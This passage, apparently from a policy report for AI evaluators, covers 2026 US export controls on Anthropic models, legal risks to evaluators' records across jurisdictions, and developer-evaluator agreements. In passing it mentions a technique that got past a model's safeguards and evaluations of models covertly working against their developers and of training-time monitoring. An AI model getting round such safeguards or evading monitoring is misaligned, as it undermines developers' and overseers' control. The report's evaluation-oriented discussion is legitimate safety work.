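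The government eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos to its own foreign employees, or to organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable stayed under control, as did access to Mythos for anyone not on the list. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

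In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Lutnick linked the end of the controls to such commitments. Even after the licence requirement ended, Anthropic kept "coordinating" with the government over which foreign partners could have Mythos.

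### Whether the order was lawful

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The 2018 Act lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The regulations let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that Fable's and Mythos's reported hacking skills give the military-intelligence concern some factual basis, but they find no precedent for applying the second provision to every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

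A more basic objection is that prompting Fable may not be a "release" of technology or source code, which a deemed export requires. The user gets text back and never sees the weights or code. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release and that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily one.

The government would probably point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models. Harvard Law Review counters with the example of object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Skilled people can, with effort, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another basis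 for control, under which an individual answer would be controlled technology if someone needed it to develop a controlled product. But the June letter covered the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, objected to the procedure. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the Act's interagency and public-notice process for identifying emerging technologies. They also asked which outside evaluators had contributed to the technical findings, and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's statutory authority.

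The objections are persuasive for a tester who only sends questions, but much weaker for one who needs deeper access, because Harvard Law Review concedes that access to the weights probably is a release. Even a good legal case would not have helped much in June. The order lasted 18 days, which is less time than most courts need to reach a decision, and a developer that faces criminal penalties will switch the model off before it contests the order.

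### What the order meant for three evaluators

An American nonprofit with foreign staff appears to have the safest position. The order restricted only its foreign staff, though for the first two weeks this distinction made no difference because Anthropic had cut off everyone. After 26 June, access depended on the annex, and a listed organisation could bring back its whole team, including foreign staff. Anthropic described the approved organisations as ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure, which would not obviously include a safety evaluator.

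The UK AI Security Institute is a foreign organisation and the letter made no exception for allies, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to give it either model. The institute had already helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. In its account of the later repair, a new filter, Anthropic names only researchers from CAISI as outside testers. CAISI belongs to the same department that issued the order.

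An evaluator in Zurich would have needed the same licence as the institute, but would have had no allied government to argue for it. An evaluator that had moved there from Berkeley would have made its position worse, because incorporating abroad would have turned it from an American organisation into a foreign one. A Chinese reader might trust a neutral evaluator more because of its distance from Washington, but the same distance may make American officials slower to license it than a British one. This is untested, because no neutral evaluator is known to have applied.

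### Mythos 5.1 and the British institute

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to American organisations only. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times' claim that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the UK institute before launch. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the institute confirmed the exclusion in a letter published in September, which said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

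Anthropic's reason for denying Britain access to Mythos 5.1 was less clear. Some British officials suspected that the US government had requested it. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language retelling of the Financial Times story, notes that nobody had confirmed this. The institute did get early access to GPT-6 Astra, which suggested that the decision concerned only one model. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not get Mythos 5.1 either, though it began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after long talks.

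Later reports strengthened the evidence of a government policy. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior administration official gave Politico the reason, "Because they're American companies", and said the policy applied to every new frontier model.

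No one has confirmed whether the White House made its request before 1 September, or whether the request caused the exclusion. Anthropic declined to comment. But when it released Mythos 5.1, it announced that it was working with the US government to expand access to foreign partners, so the government was probably involved in some way. OpenAI's handling of Astra doesn't rule this out, because the White House had asked the companies only to let American testers go first, and those testers may already have finished with Astra.

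This kind of request is harder for an evaluator to deal with than the June order because there is no licence to apply for and no legal text to challenge in court. The developer can refuse, but Anthropic had good reason to comply, since it had recently obtained the return of two models partly by promising closer cooperation. The standards behind American testing were not public. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that groups on the left and the right had asked the administration to publish its AI security framework.

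Commentators interpreted the institute's exclusion differently. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute said that any British AI strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "is unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, called the exclusion a "worrying precedent" and noted that the institute has more overall capacity than CAISI. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, blamed the reliance on voluntary testing and wanted governments to make testing mandatory. A British mandate could give developers a reason to push back in Washington, but it could not authorise an American company to break an American export order.

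On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. Narayan spoke of a long relationship with the United States built on trust, but added that anyone who relies on another country's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

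### The rule of November 2026

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export control specifically for model weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It remained in the regulations for nearly two years, but the Trump administration never enforced it. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the control covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and required a licence for every destination, with a presumption of denial for most. BIS did not believe that any model then met the threshold.

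A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, formally removes that control. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describe the measure as aimed almost entirely at chips. The rule also gives BIS a new power to send is-informed letters, which can require licences for specified items going to certain people or places. Unless BIS sends such a letter, an evaluator abroad is freer than it would have been under an enforced Diffusion Rule. But it has less warning of restrictions, because a fixed threshold would have let it work out in advance which models it could not access.

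Neither law firm mentions an exception for safety evaluators. The exceptions they describe cover certain companies with American headquarters or parents, some preapproved buyers in the United Arab Emirates, and systems that only recommend products or content.

The chip provisions matter to an evaluator that wants to run models on its own computers. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States or has an American parent. So an independent local evaluator in Singapore might have to wait for a licence, while a branch of an American firm would not. Switzerland is not among the countries added to the requirement.

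Another provision would complicate running a neutral facility open to both American and Chinese developers. Chip exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre, in any country, will provide companies headquartered in China with more than a set amount of computing power, equivalent to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An evaluator with a few dozen chips would fall far below this threshold, but a facility built to run several frontier models might exceed it, particularly since BIS counts linked data centres together. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has clear authority for all of these rules, because the bureau had supported a bill, which never passed, to give it power over remote access.

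### Chinese developers and published weights

Evaluators of a Chinese model would face a similar problem under different laws. China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, applies when controlled items leave the country and also when Chinese citizens or organisations provide them to foreigners, which resembles the American deemed export. A separate government catalogue lists technologies that companies are prohibited from exporting and others that they need a licence to export. The catalogue's 2020 revision added some AI technologies, including systems that recommend content to people based on data about them.

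Data controls also apply. Besides the rules on local storage, the Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. A developer in Hangzhou that invited evaluators from Geneva would have to determine whether its weights, training code and logs fall under the export catalogue, and whether any of the records count as "important data". The authorities have wide discretion over both questions. The developer might well prefer evaluators from Geneva to ones from San Francisco, but it would need Beijing's agreement before it could act on that preference.

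Openly published weights remove much of the problem. The American regulations exempt software that its makers have distributed widely, and the 2025 control on weights left out published models for the same reason. Anyone in any country can download such a model and test it, and no government can recall the copies. Neutrality also matters less, because a sceptical ministry can run the same tests itself instead of trusting the evaluator.

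The weights don't show how the developer trained the model, what its internal tests found, or how it uses unreleased systems, so an audit of the company still needs its consent and its government's. A hosted version may have filters that the download lacks. Large models also need a lot of hardware, so the chip rules still matter. A developer cannot withdraw published weights, which is a strong reason not to publish the most dangerous models, the ones that governments most want tested.

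### What an evaluator can arrange beforehand

The best protection would be a licence already in place when an order arrives. The developer, as the exporter, normally has to apply, so the evaluator should ask it early whether the model or any of the documents already need a licence. If so, the application should name the evaluator and each foreign member of the team. An application made after an order may come too late for a four-week test, and the four House members were still asking in June what criteria and timetable the department used. The annex to Lutnick's second letter is a better model because it covered an organisation together with its foreign employees, so employees did not need approval one by one.

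Evaluators can also prepare staff lists. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to map which users had access to the models, directly or through software that passes requests along, and whether any are foreign nationals. An evaluator should do the same for its contractors and automated testing tools, so that it knows who can continue if an order comes. It shouldn't remove foreign colleagues before a rule requires it.

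Separate accounts with verified identities might have helped in June, when Anthropic shut everyone out because it couldn't tell who its users were. An evaluator with 12 named testers could supply their passports in advance. The developer would then not have to close everything, though it might still choose to.

Working on site makes identity checks easy, but it may increase the legal exposure of foreign staff, because reading training code in the office is much closer to a classic deemed export than sending prompts from abroad. A mixed team might reasonably assign code and technical documents to its American members and interviews about company policy to the others, if the export lawyers agree.

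An evaluator should also run the tests that need the live model first and save complete transcripts, so that it can still write a report if it loses access partway through. The UK institute finished its tests of Fable before the June letter, so the letter could not interrupt them. The evaluator should also record which model produced each answer, because Anthropic sends requests that Fable's filters block to Opus 4.8, an older model.

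None of this binds the developer's government, wherever the evaluator is based. A host state with close ties to Washington can complain and sometimes get a decision reversed, as Britain apparently did in October. A neutral state would have less influence in Washington, which could apply the same controls to that state's evaluators. If readers in Beijing need assurance about a closed American model without Washington being able to interrupt it, the two governments would have to agree on access before anyone chose a city.

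## Protecting an evaluator's records from government demands

After testing ends, the evaluator still holds files that several governments may be able to demand. A neutral host state can help more with protecting these files than with access to models, because some countries make it a crime to hand certain records directly to a foreign government. This protection is narrower than Switzerland's reputation for secrecy suggests, and it depends on who holds each file, who can open it, and which courts have power over those people.

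### What an evaluator holds

An evaluator that worked only through an API may have little more than transcripts and drafts. One that also audited the company, or ran the model itself, may have all of the following:

- Transcripts contain the questions put to the model and its answers. A hostile intelligence service could look in them for prompts that defeat the safeguards, or for working attack code. The developer could train its next model on the questions, and a prosecutor could use the answers as evidence after an incident.
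- Weights, including checkpoints (copies saved during training), would let a state or rival run the model without its safeguards.
- Unreleased findings can move share prices and embarrass ministers. Investors, competitors and regulators would all like to see them early.
- Interview notes may show which employees criticised the company. Its managers would want them, and so would anyone suing it.
- Personal data include the names of staff and interviewees, and sometimes customers' conversations in logs that the evaluator reviewed.

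The developer usually has its own copy of the transcripts, so a government that can order the developer to produce them has little reason to seek them from the evaluator. Interview notes and draft findings may exist only in the evaluator's files, so they need the most protection.

### The United States

In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft argued that warrants traditionally stop at the border. The government replied that this kind of warrant worked like a subpoena, which makes the recipient produce whatever it controls, wherever the material is. In 2016 the Second Circuit agreed with Microsoft in *Microsoft v. U.S.* Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering the case. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains that a provider must now obey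 such a warrant for any data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data are abroad. The warrant still requires probable cause that the messages contain evidence of a crime.

The CLOUD Act probably doesn't cover an organisation that tests models and stores its own notes. The operative provision, *18 U.S.C. § 2713*, applies to providers of electronic communication services and of remote computing services, and the second category means computing offered to the public. The organisation's email provider and cloud host are covered, so prosecutors can demand its records from them, and a court can forbid them to tell the organisation.

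The Act's reach also depends on what the provider controls. *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control'* (2019) points out that the Act does not define that phrase. American courts disagree about its meaning in civil cases. Federal courts in New York tend to ask whether a company has the practical ability to get the documents, while the federal appeals court that covers California asks whether it has a legal right to them. In a 1999 price-fixing case about citric acid, the California court held that the American firm in the Coopers & Lybrand accounting network did not control papers at the network's Swiss firm, because the two were separate businesses and neither could order the other to hand over its files. An evaluator with offices in both countries could rely on this ruling only if it actually ran them as separate organisations.

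Prosecutors can also subpoena the evaluator itself, without relying on the CLOUD Act, if an American court has jurisdiction over it. The US Treasury obtained records from SWIFT, the Belgian bank-messaging cooperative, by subpoenaing its American data centre. Someone suing a developer can also subpoena an evaluator, so a rival company might obtain its files through a lawsuit. American courts can order US nationals living abroad to produce documents, including an American director of a Geneva evaluator.

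Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government compel communications companies to help it target foreigners outside the United States, without suspicion of a crime or a separate warrant for each person. A Swiss evaluator studying models that governments consider strategic would be a plausible target, and would not learn of the order to its American email provider. In 2024 Congress widened the range of companies that must assist but renewed the power only until April 2026, so an evaluator should check the law's current terms. American agencies can also intercept communications abroad without any company's cooperation, wherever the evaluator has its legal seat.

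### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets ministers, with a judge's approval, serve a technical capability notice on a telecommunications operator. The notice can require the operator to keep the ability to remove encryption it has applied, so that it can comply with later warrants. The operator must not reveal the notice without permission. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from British customers after newspapers reported that it had received one. The Act defines an operator so broadly that an evaluator running its own network might qualify, but notices are more likely to go to the companies that carry and store its files. A London evaluator therefore can't honestly promise a developer that it will report every government demand. British police can also seek an ordinary court order against the evaluator, and if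 its files are encrypted, a further notice can require it to hand over the key.

The EU's rules on electronic evidence have applied since 18 August 2026. Under the E-Evidence Regulation, a prosecutor in one member state can order a service provider in another to produce data directly, without asking that country's authorities to collect it. The provider normally has 10 days to comply, or eight hours in urgent cases, according to Baker McKenzie's *European criminal law enforcement is stepping up* (2026). A separate order requires the provider to preserve data for at least 60 days while prosecutors prepare a request. Providers must name a contact point in the EU.

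According to the law firm Heuking (2026), the Regulation covers companies that offer communication or data-processing services, and what a business does matters more than its formal industry. An evaluator that writes reports would normally fall outside it, but one that ran a platform where hundreds of outside testers exchanged messages might be covered. Orders under the Regulation serve criminal proceedings only, so an intelligence agency or an AI regulator would need some other legal power to demand records.

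China's legal power to demand records depends mainly on whether a person or organisation is Chinese or keeps data in the country. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and the Data Security Law requires them to cooperate when the police or state-security bodies lawfully collect data. Beijing denies that it asks companies to break other countries' laws, and lawyers disagree about how far these duties apply to citizens abroad. An evaluator in Shanghai would have far less chance of contesting a demand in court than Microsoft had. The realistic concern for an evaluator in Geneva is pressure on an employee with family in China, which Swiss law can do little to prevent.

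### Laws that forbid handing records over

Some states have blocking statutes, which prohibit people from complying with foreign demands that don't come through official channels. The best known is Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code (*Swiss Criminal Code*, droit-bilingue.ch). It punishes anyone who, without lawful authority, does a public authority's job for a foreign state on Swiss soil, and anyone who helps. The penalty is a fine or up to three years in prison, and at least one year in serious cases. Gathering evidence for a court counts as a public authority's job in Switzerland, although private lawyers do it routinely in the United States.

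Article 273 protects secrets whether or not a foreign state has asked for them. According to Lawbrary's *Swiss Criminal Code*, it applies to anyone who makes a manufacturing or trade secret available to a foreign official agency, a foreign organisation or a private enterprise. Swiss lawyers generally read it as protecting secrets with some connection to the Swiss economy. It would therefore protect a Zurich bank's system that an evaluator had tested, but it is doubtful that it would protect a Californian developer's weights just because a copy was in Geneva.

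Swiss courts enforce Article 271. The chairman of a Swiss asset-management company reported his firm to the US Justice Department in 2012 because some clients had probably evaded American tax. The department declined to request the client files through official channels. In November 2013 he flew to the United States and, through a lawyer, gave the department a USB stick with 109 files, according to the judgment in Omnilex's *Unauthorized transfer of client files to the US authority*. He had no Swiss permit for the transfer, but he had obtained a legal opinion from a university professor, and the first round of the case concerned whether he could be excused for misunderstanding the law. The Federal Supreme Court treated the transfer as a crime in 2021, according to Villard's *Transfer of client data to the United States* (2021).

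The case is uncomfortable for an evaluator because the defendant handed over the files in America hoping for a settlement, not under a court order. Mondaq's *New precedent does not provide clear guidance* reports that the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, filed the complaint against him. As the title suggests, the ruling left the boundaries of Article 271 unclear. Client files also differ from an evaluator's own test results, so the case doesn't prove that sending transcripts abroad would be a crime.

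France's blocking statute, a 1968 law that parliament strengthened in 1980, forbids people to request or supply economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information as evidence for foreign proceedings, except under a treaty. It would probably cover most test records, but French courts have rarely punished anyone under it. Since 2022, companies that receive a foreign demand have had to notify a government office, which advises within a month whether the law applies. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids disclosing data to foreign courts and police without approval. The ban isn't limited to secret or technical material, so it would cover every record on an evaluator's server in Shanghai.

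American courts do not treat these laws as decisive. In 1987, the Supreme Court held that the French statute did not deprive American courts of the power to order a company to produce evidence. Judges weigh the importance of the documents, other ways of getting them and both countries' interests. They give more weight to the threat of prosecution if the foreign state actually prosecutes, so the man's loss in the 2021 Swiss case may help an evaluator in an American court.

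Blocking statutes still allow foreign prosecutors to seek evidence through mutual legal assistance. Prosecutors send a request to the other government, whose authorities decide whether to collect the evidence. Switzerland and the United States have had a treaty for criminal cases since the 1970s, and forcible measures normally require that the conduct be a crime in both countries. Swiss law also lists grounds for refusal. For example, Omnilex's *Mutual Assistance Act* shows that a Swiss acquittal usually rules out assistance. The process can take months and the foreign government may still get the records, but a Swiss authority reviews the demand first.

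Switzerland has recently made cooperation in civil cases easier. Athanas explains in *New rules to facilitate cross border civil proceedings effective 1 January 2026* that foreign courts and litigants can now question witnesses in Switzerland by video without prior authorisation. Parties to an American lawsuit could therefore question an evaluator's staff in Geneva about their work.

### Reporting to a foreign regulator

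Article 271 protects an evaluator from foreign authorities but can also prevent it from working for them. An evaluator that publishes its report for everyone is acting for itself. But suppose the European AI Office hires a Zurich evaluator to check whether a Swiss developer complies with the AI Act, and the evaluator interviews employees and copies logs at the developer's office. Swiss prosecutors could see that as an official investigation in Switzerland for a foreign authority. The developer's consent might not make it legal, because the article protects Swiss sovereignty, which a private company can't waive.

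Remote testing of an American model for the same client would be less risky, since nobody would be investigating a company in Switzerland. The risk would increase if the AI Office ordered the evaluator to hand over its raw files. Even voluntary reports could raise a problem under Article 273 if they revealed a Swiss customer's trade secrets. The customer can normally consent to disclosure, so the evaluator should get written consent before the test.

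In 2012, the law blog margaretroselaw warned that a Swiss company risked prosecution if it produced even its own documents in response to a foreign subpoena. The blog set out three ways to get authority, which an evaluator could use: a Swiss statute on judicial assistance, an international agreement, or an individual permit. Swiss finance law could be a model for a more permanent solution. The *Finanzmarktaufsichtsgesetz* (2026), published in the Swiss official gazette, the Bundesblatt, provides for direct inspections in Switzerland by foreign financial supervisors. They may examine a Swiss company that performs essential functions for an institution they supervise, but they may inspect only those functions and see only the information they need. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, itself collects data linked to individual clients' investments or deposits.

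An AI evaluator would need something similar if its main readers were regulators in Brussels or London. Without it, the evaluator might have to seek a permit for each project, which would give Swiss officials influence over its work that the regulators might dislike.

### The Swiss surveillance dispute

Neither article limits Switzerland's own authorities. According to Garbarski's *Court allows prosecution authorities to copy electronic devices on seizure*, the Federal Supreme Court in January 2026 allowed prosecutors to copy a phone or other device as soon as they seize it, without waiting out the three days the owner has to request sealing.

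Switzerland has also made an exception to Article 271 for EU prosecutors. Swiss technology companies that serve EU customers faced a choice between breaking the EU's evidence rules and breaking the Swiss Criminal Code. On 28 October 2026, the government responded by letting these companies apply for special permits, valid for up to two years, to send data directly to an EU criminal authority that has ordered their release (Steiger, 2026, *Schweizer Tech-Unternehmen dürfen Kundendaten direkt an EU-Strafverfolgungsbehörden herausgeben*). The permits do not cover American demands, and the government presents them as a stopgap until it has a permanent legal basis. An evaluator whose email is with a Swiss provider should therefore ask whether the provider has such a permit.

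The proposal to widen surveillance duties has caused a larger dispute. In January 2025 the government opened a consultation on revised rules for companies that provide communications, including messaging, cloud, email and virtual private network services. According to Watson's *Bundesrat steht bei geplanter Verschärfung der digitalen Überwachung auf die Bremse*, a service with 5,000 users would have had to store IP addresses so that the authorities could identify its users, and one with more than a million would also have had to keep data such as users' locations for six months. Opponents included parties from the Greens to the right-wing Swiss People's Party, and 19 organisations signed a protest letter, which Statewatch published in *Swiss government urged to rethink mass telecoms surveillance plan*.

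Proton, the Geneva company behind Proton Mail, complained that the plan would massively extend state surveillance. In July 2025 it decided not to host its AI servers in Switzerland, as Swissinfo's *Proton does not trust Switzerland to host its AI servers* (2025) reported. In February 2026 the government agreed to reconsider the plan. It ordered an outside study of the effects on companies and promised a second consultation, which both chambers of parliament had demanded, according to Swissinfo's *Bund geht bei der Fernmeldeüberwachung über die Bücher*. The plan was still a proposal in September, when Zhang (2026), in *Switzerland juggles fighting crime against threat to tech-privacy industry*, reported that Proton had halted its plans to invest in Swiss infrastructure.

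Proton sells privacy services and was lobbying against the proposed rules, so its announcements are partly a bargaining tactic. Its decisions about where to keep its servers are better evidence than its complaints, because moving servers costs money. An evaluator with 30 employees and no communications service would probably have no duties under the proposed rules, but the companies that carry its messages might.

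A separate bill could matter more to an evaluator of strategic technology. Swissinfo's *Switzerland mulls enhanced intelligence service powers* reported that in January 2026 the government sent parliament a plan to strengthen the Federal Intelligence Service, including access to banking data in cases of serious threats. The lower house backed wider powers by 111 votes to 40 in June, according to Privacy Guides Community's *Switzerland's Lower House votes to expand Federal Intelligence Service powers* (2026), citing the broadcaster RTS. The bill covers terrorism, extremism, espionage and attacks on infrastructure. The theft of a frontier model could plausibly lead to an espionage investigation, and the investigators would want the evaluator's records.

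### Moving test records across borders

Data-protection law applies to interview notes, staff lists and any customer conversations in the records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets this data go freely to countries whose protection the European Commission considers adequate, including Switzerland and the UK. American companies can receive it under a certification scheme that most American nonprofits can't join. Swiss law has similar rules. An evaluator in Geneva or Paris that sends interview notes to a nonprofit partner in Berkeley would therefore usually need standard contract clauses and an assessment of whether American surveillance undermines them.

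The Regulation also has a blocking provision. Under Article 48, a foreign court order alone is no basis for transferring personal data, and European authorities will recognise one only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual assistance treaty. The provision covers names in an interview file but not a transcript without personal data. Evaluators can avoid much of the trouble by replacing names with codes before a file leaves Europe and keeping the list matching codes to names there.

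Trade secret law protects the developer's material and the evaluator's unpublished tests, but in the EU and the United States it does so only if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. A developer that let unencrypted weights pass through several countries could weaken its claim against someone who later copied them. It will therefore want to know where every copy is, and may refuse to let any copy leave its home country.

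The exceptions for reporting wrongdoing also differ between jurisdictions. American law protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a US official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but the provision doesn't mention foreign officials. EU law has an exception for revealing misconduct in the public interest. If an evaluator in Geneva found evidence of a crime in an American company's logs and sent the logs to EU officials, it might have a defence in the EU but none under the American provision, and it might also have broken Swiss law.

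### An American subpoena for files in Geneva

Suppose an evaluator, a Swiss association with 20 staff in Geneva and four in San Francisco, has tested an American developer's unreleased model. A month later the model breaks into a hospital network, and American prosecutors want everything the evaluator knew. The evaluator's files are in Geneva: transcripts, a draft report warning about hacking, and notes of interviews with nine of the developer's employees.

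If an American cloud company holds the files, the prosecutors can get a warrant under the CLOUD Act even if the server is in Geneva, and the evaluator might not hear about it until much later. If the provider is Swiss and has no American business, the warrant will probably achieve nothing, and the prosecutors will turn to the evaluator.

Prosecutors might serve a grand jury subpoena on the San Francisco office of a Swiss association to get its files in Geneva. If the office is a branch of the association, both are the same legal person, and the association controls its own files. If the office is a separate American nonprofit, a California court would ask whether it has a legal right to obtain the Geneva files. In re Citric Acid Litigation gives the nonprofit a good argument that it does not, unless its contract with the association grants that right. The argument is much weaker if the American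 staff can log in and download the files, and prosecutors can then order them to produce what they can already access.

If the court finds control and orders production, a Geneva employee who gathers the files and sends them risks prosecution under Article 271. Taking them to California on a USB stick would repeat what the asset manager did. If the association refuses, the American court can fine it. In the 1980s a court fined the Swiss commodities company Marc Rich $50,000 a day for withholding documents from a grand jury. Swiss authorities then seized the papers to stop them leaving the country, but the fines continued.

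The association's lawyers should immediately ask the prosecutors to use the mutual assistance treaty, and ask the court to suspend any penalty in the meantime. Under the treaty, Swiss authorities could collect the files lawfully. A treaty request would probably succeed because hacking a hospital is a crime in both countries. The lawyers could also apply for an individual Swiss permit. But the prosecutors can decline to use the treaty, as the Justice Department did in 2012, and the association would then have to choose which country's law to break.

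Being based in Geneva would thus have given the association several months' delay, a Swiss review and perhaps a narrower demand, but it would probably not have kept the files from the prosecutors permanently. An international organisation with immunity for its archives would be in a stronger position, but an ordinary association has no such immunity. The developer's logs were in California, so the prosecutors could have demanded those from the start.

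### Encryption, split custody and deletion

If the evaluator encrypts files before uploading them and keeps the only key, a warrant to the cloud company yields unreadable data, however broadly a court interprets "control". This protects the evaluator from secret demands to its suppliers, which it would otherwise have no chance to contest. Encryption doesn't protect the evaluator from an order to produce the files or the key, hide who wrote to whom, or secure a file while it is open on a compromised laptop.

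Splitting the key makes it harder to use one country's courts to open the files. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a key. To let any three of five holders recover the key, the evaluator treats it as a number K, picks two random numbers, a and b, and gives holder number x the remainder when K + ax + bx² is divided by a large prime number. Any three holders can calculate K from their values, but two holders learn nothing about it, even with unlimited computing power, because their values fit every possible K equally well.

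If the five holders were in Switzerland, Singapore, Kenya, Brazil and Norway, no government could open the files by compelling the one holder within its reach. But a court may order the evaluator to retrieve the shares if it thinks the holders would return them on request, so the holders must be independent organisations with a real right to refuse. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* similarly argues that companies can shelter cloud data from the exclusive reach of American law by changing who manages it. Split custody also slows daily work, so it suits archived interview notes better than files the team is still using.

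An evaluator can limit what a government can seize from it by deleting personal data and raw logs on a fixed schedule, or by reading sensitive documents only on the developer's machines. It must set the schedule beforehand and suspend deletion when it expects an investigation, because destroying evidence to obstruct one is a serious crime in the United States and elsewhere.

Deletion also makes the evaluator's report harder to check. A sceptical reader may want the transcripts years later, after a model has caused harm that the report failed to predict. The evaluator could publish a cryptographic hash of each transcript, a short code that would show whether a surviving copy had been altered but could not restore a deleted one. For tests of dangerous skills, the evaluator might keep the transcripts under a split key and delete the names. For interviews, it might be better to keep only the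 conclusions, because the employees who spoke to the evaluator would suffer most from a successful demand.

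## Setting the contract terms on secrecy, publication and disputes

An evaluator that keeps its files safe from every government may still be unable to publish their contents. The contract that gives it access usually gives the developer a redaction right, which lets the developer remove information from the report before publication. The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made in autumn 2026 differ widely in the scope of this right. The contract's governing law matters less often, but it determines what a court can do in a dispute.

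### The agreements of autumn 2026

The companies and evaluators negotiated during a public dispute. In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said the difficulty was that a company's most valuable information may also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks. On 14 October METR published its own conditions, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

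Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company would show it to evaluators, who would publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly. The third adds access close to an employee's. METR is in the third tier, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

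OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four agreements on 16 November, with protocols for disputes, conversations with staff, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication. The table compares them with Anthropic's agreement with METR, using the parties' announcements and press accounts.

| Agreement | Work and length | Access | Developer's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risk assessments by six METR staff; no reported end date | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Narrowly defined redactions; no veto over findings |
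| OpenAI and Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developer; six staff for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved employees | May withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical reasons; may redact confidential information |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), then probably a test of its monitoring systems | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records | Sets the run and agrees the access; METR chooses its priorities within them |
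| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks from early December | A handful of models, their written reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts | Approves Transluce's staff; may have non-public information redacted; no published results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs; length not clear | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish |

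METR and Transluce work unpaid, but the payment terms for Apollo and Goodfire are less clear. thezvi thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contracting for OpenAI, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined.

Transluce's terms are the most fully public. It can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. The committee is separate from OpenAI's managers but still part of OpenAI's own governance. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. Transluce will test at least one such model,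 and its public report could not describe a serious fault in it, even though Apollo has argued that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally.

### OpenAI's attestation rule

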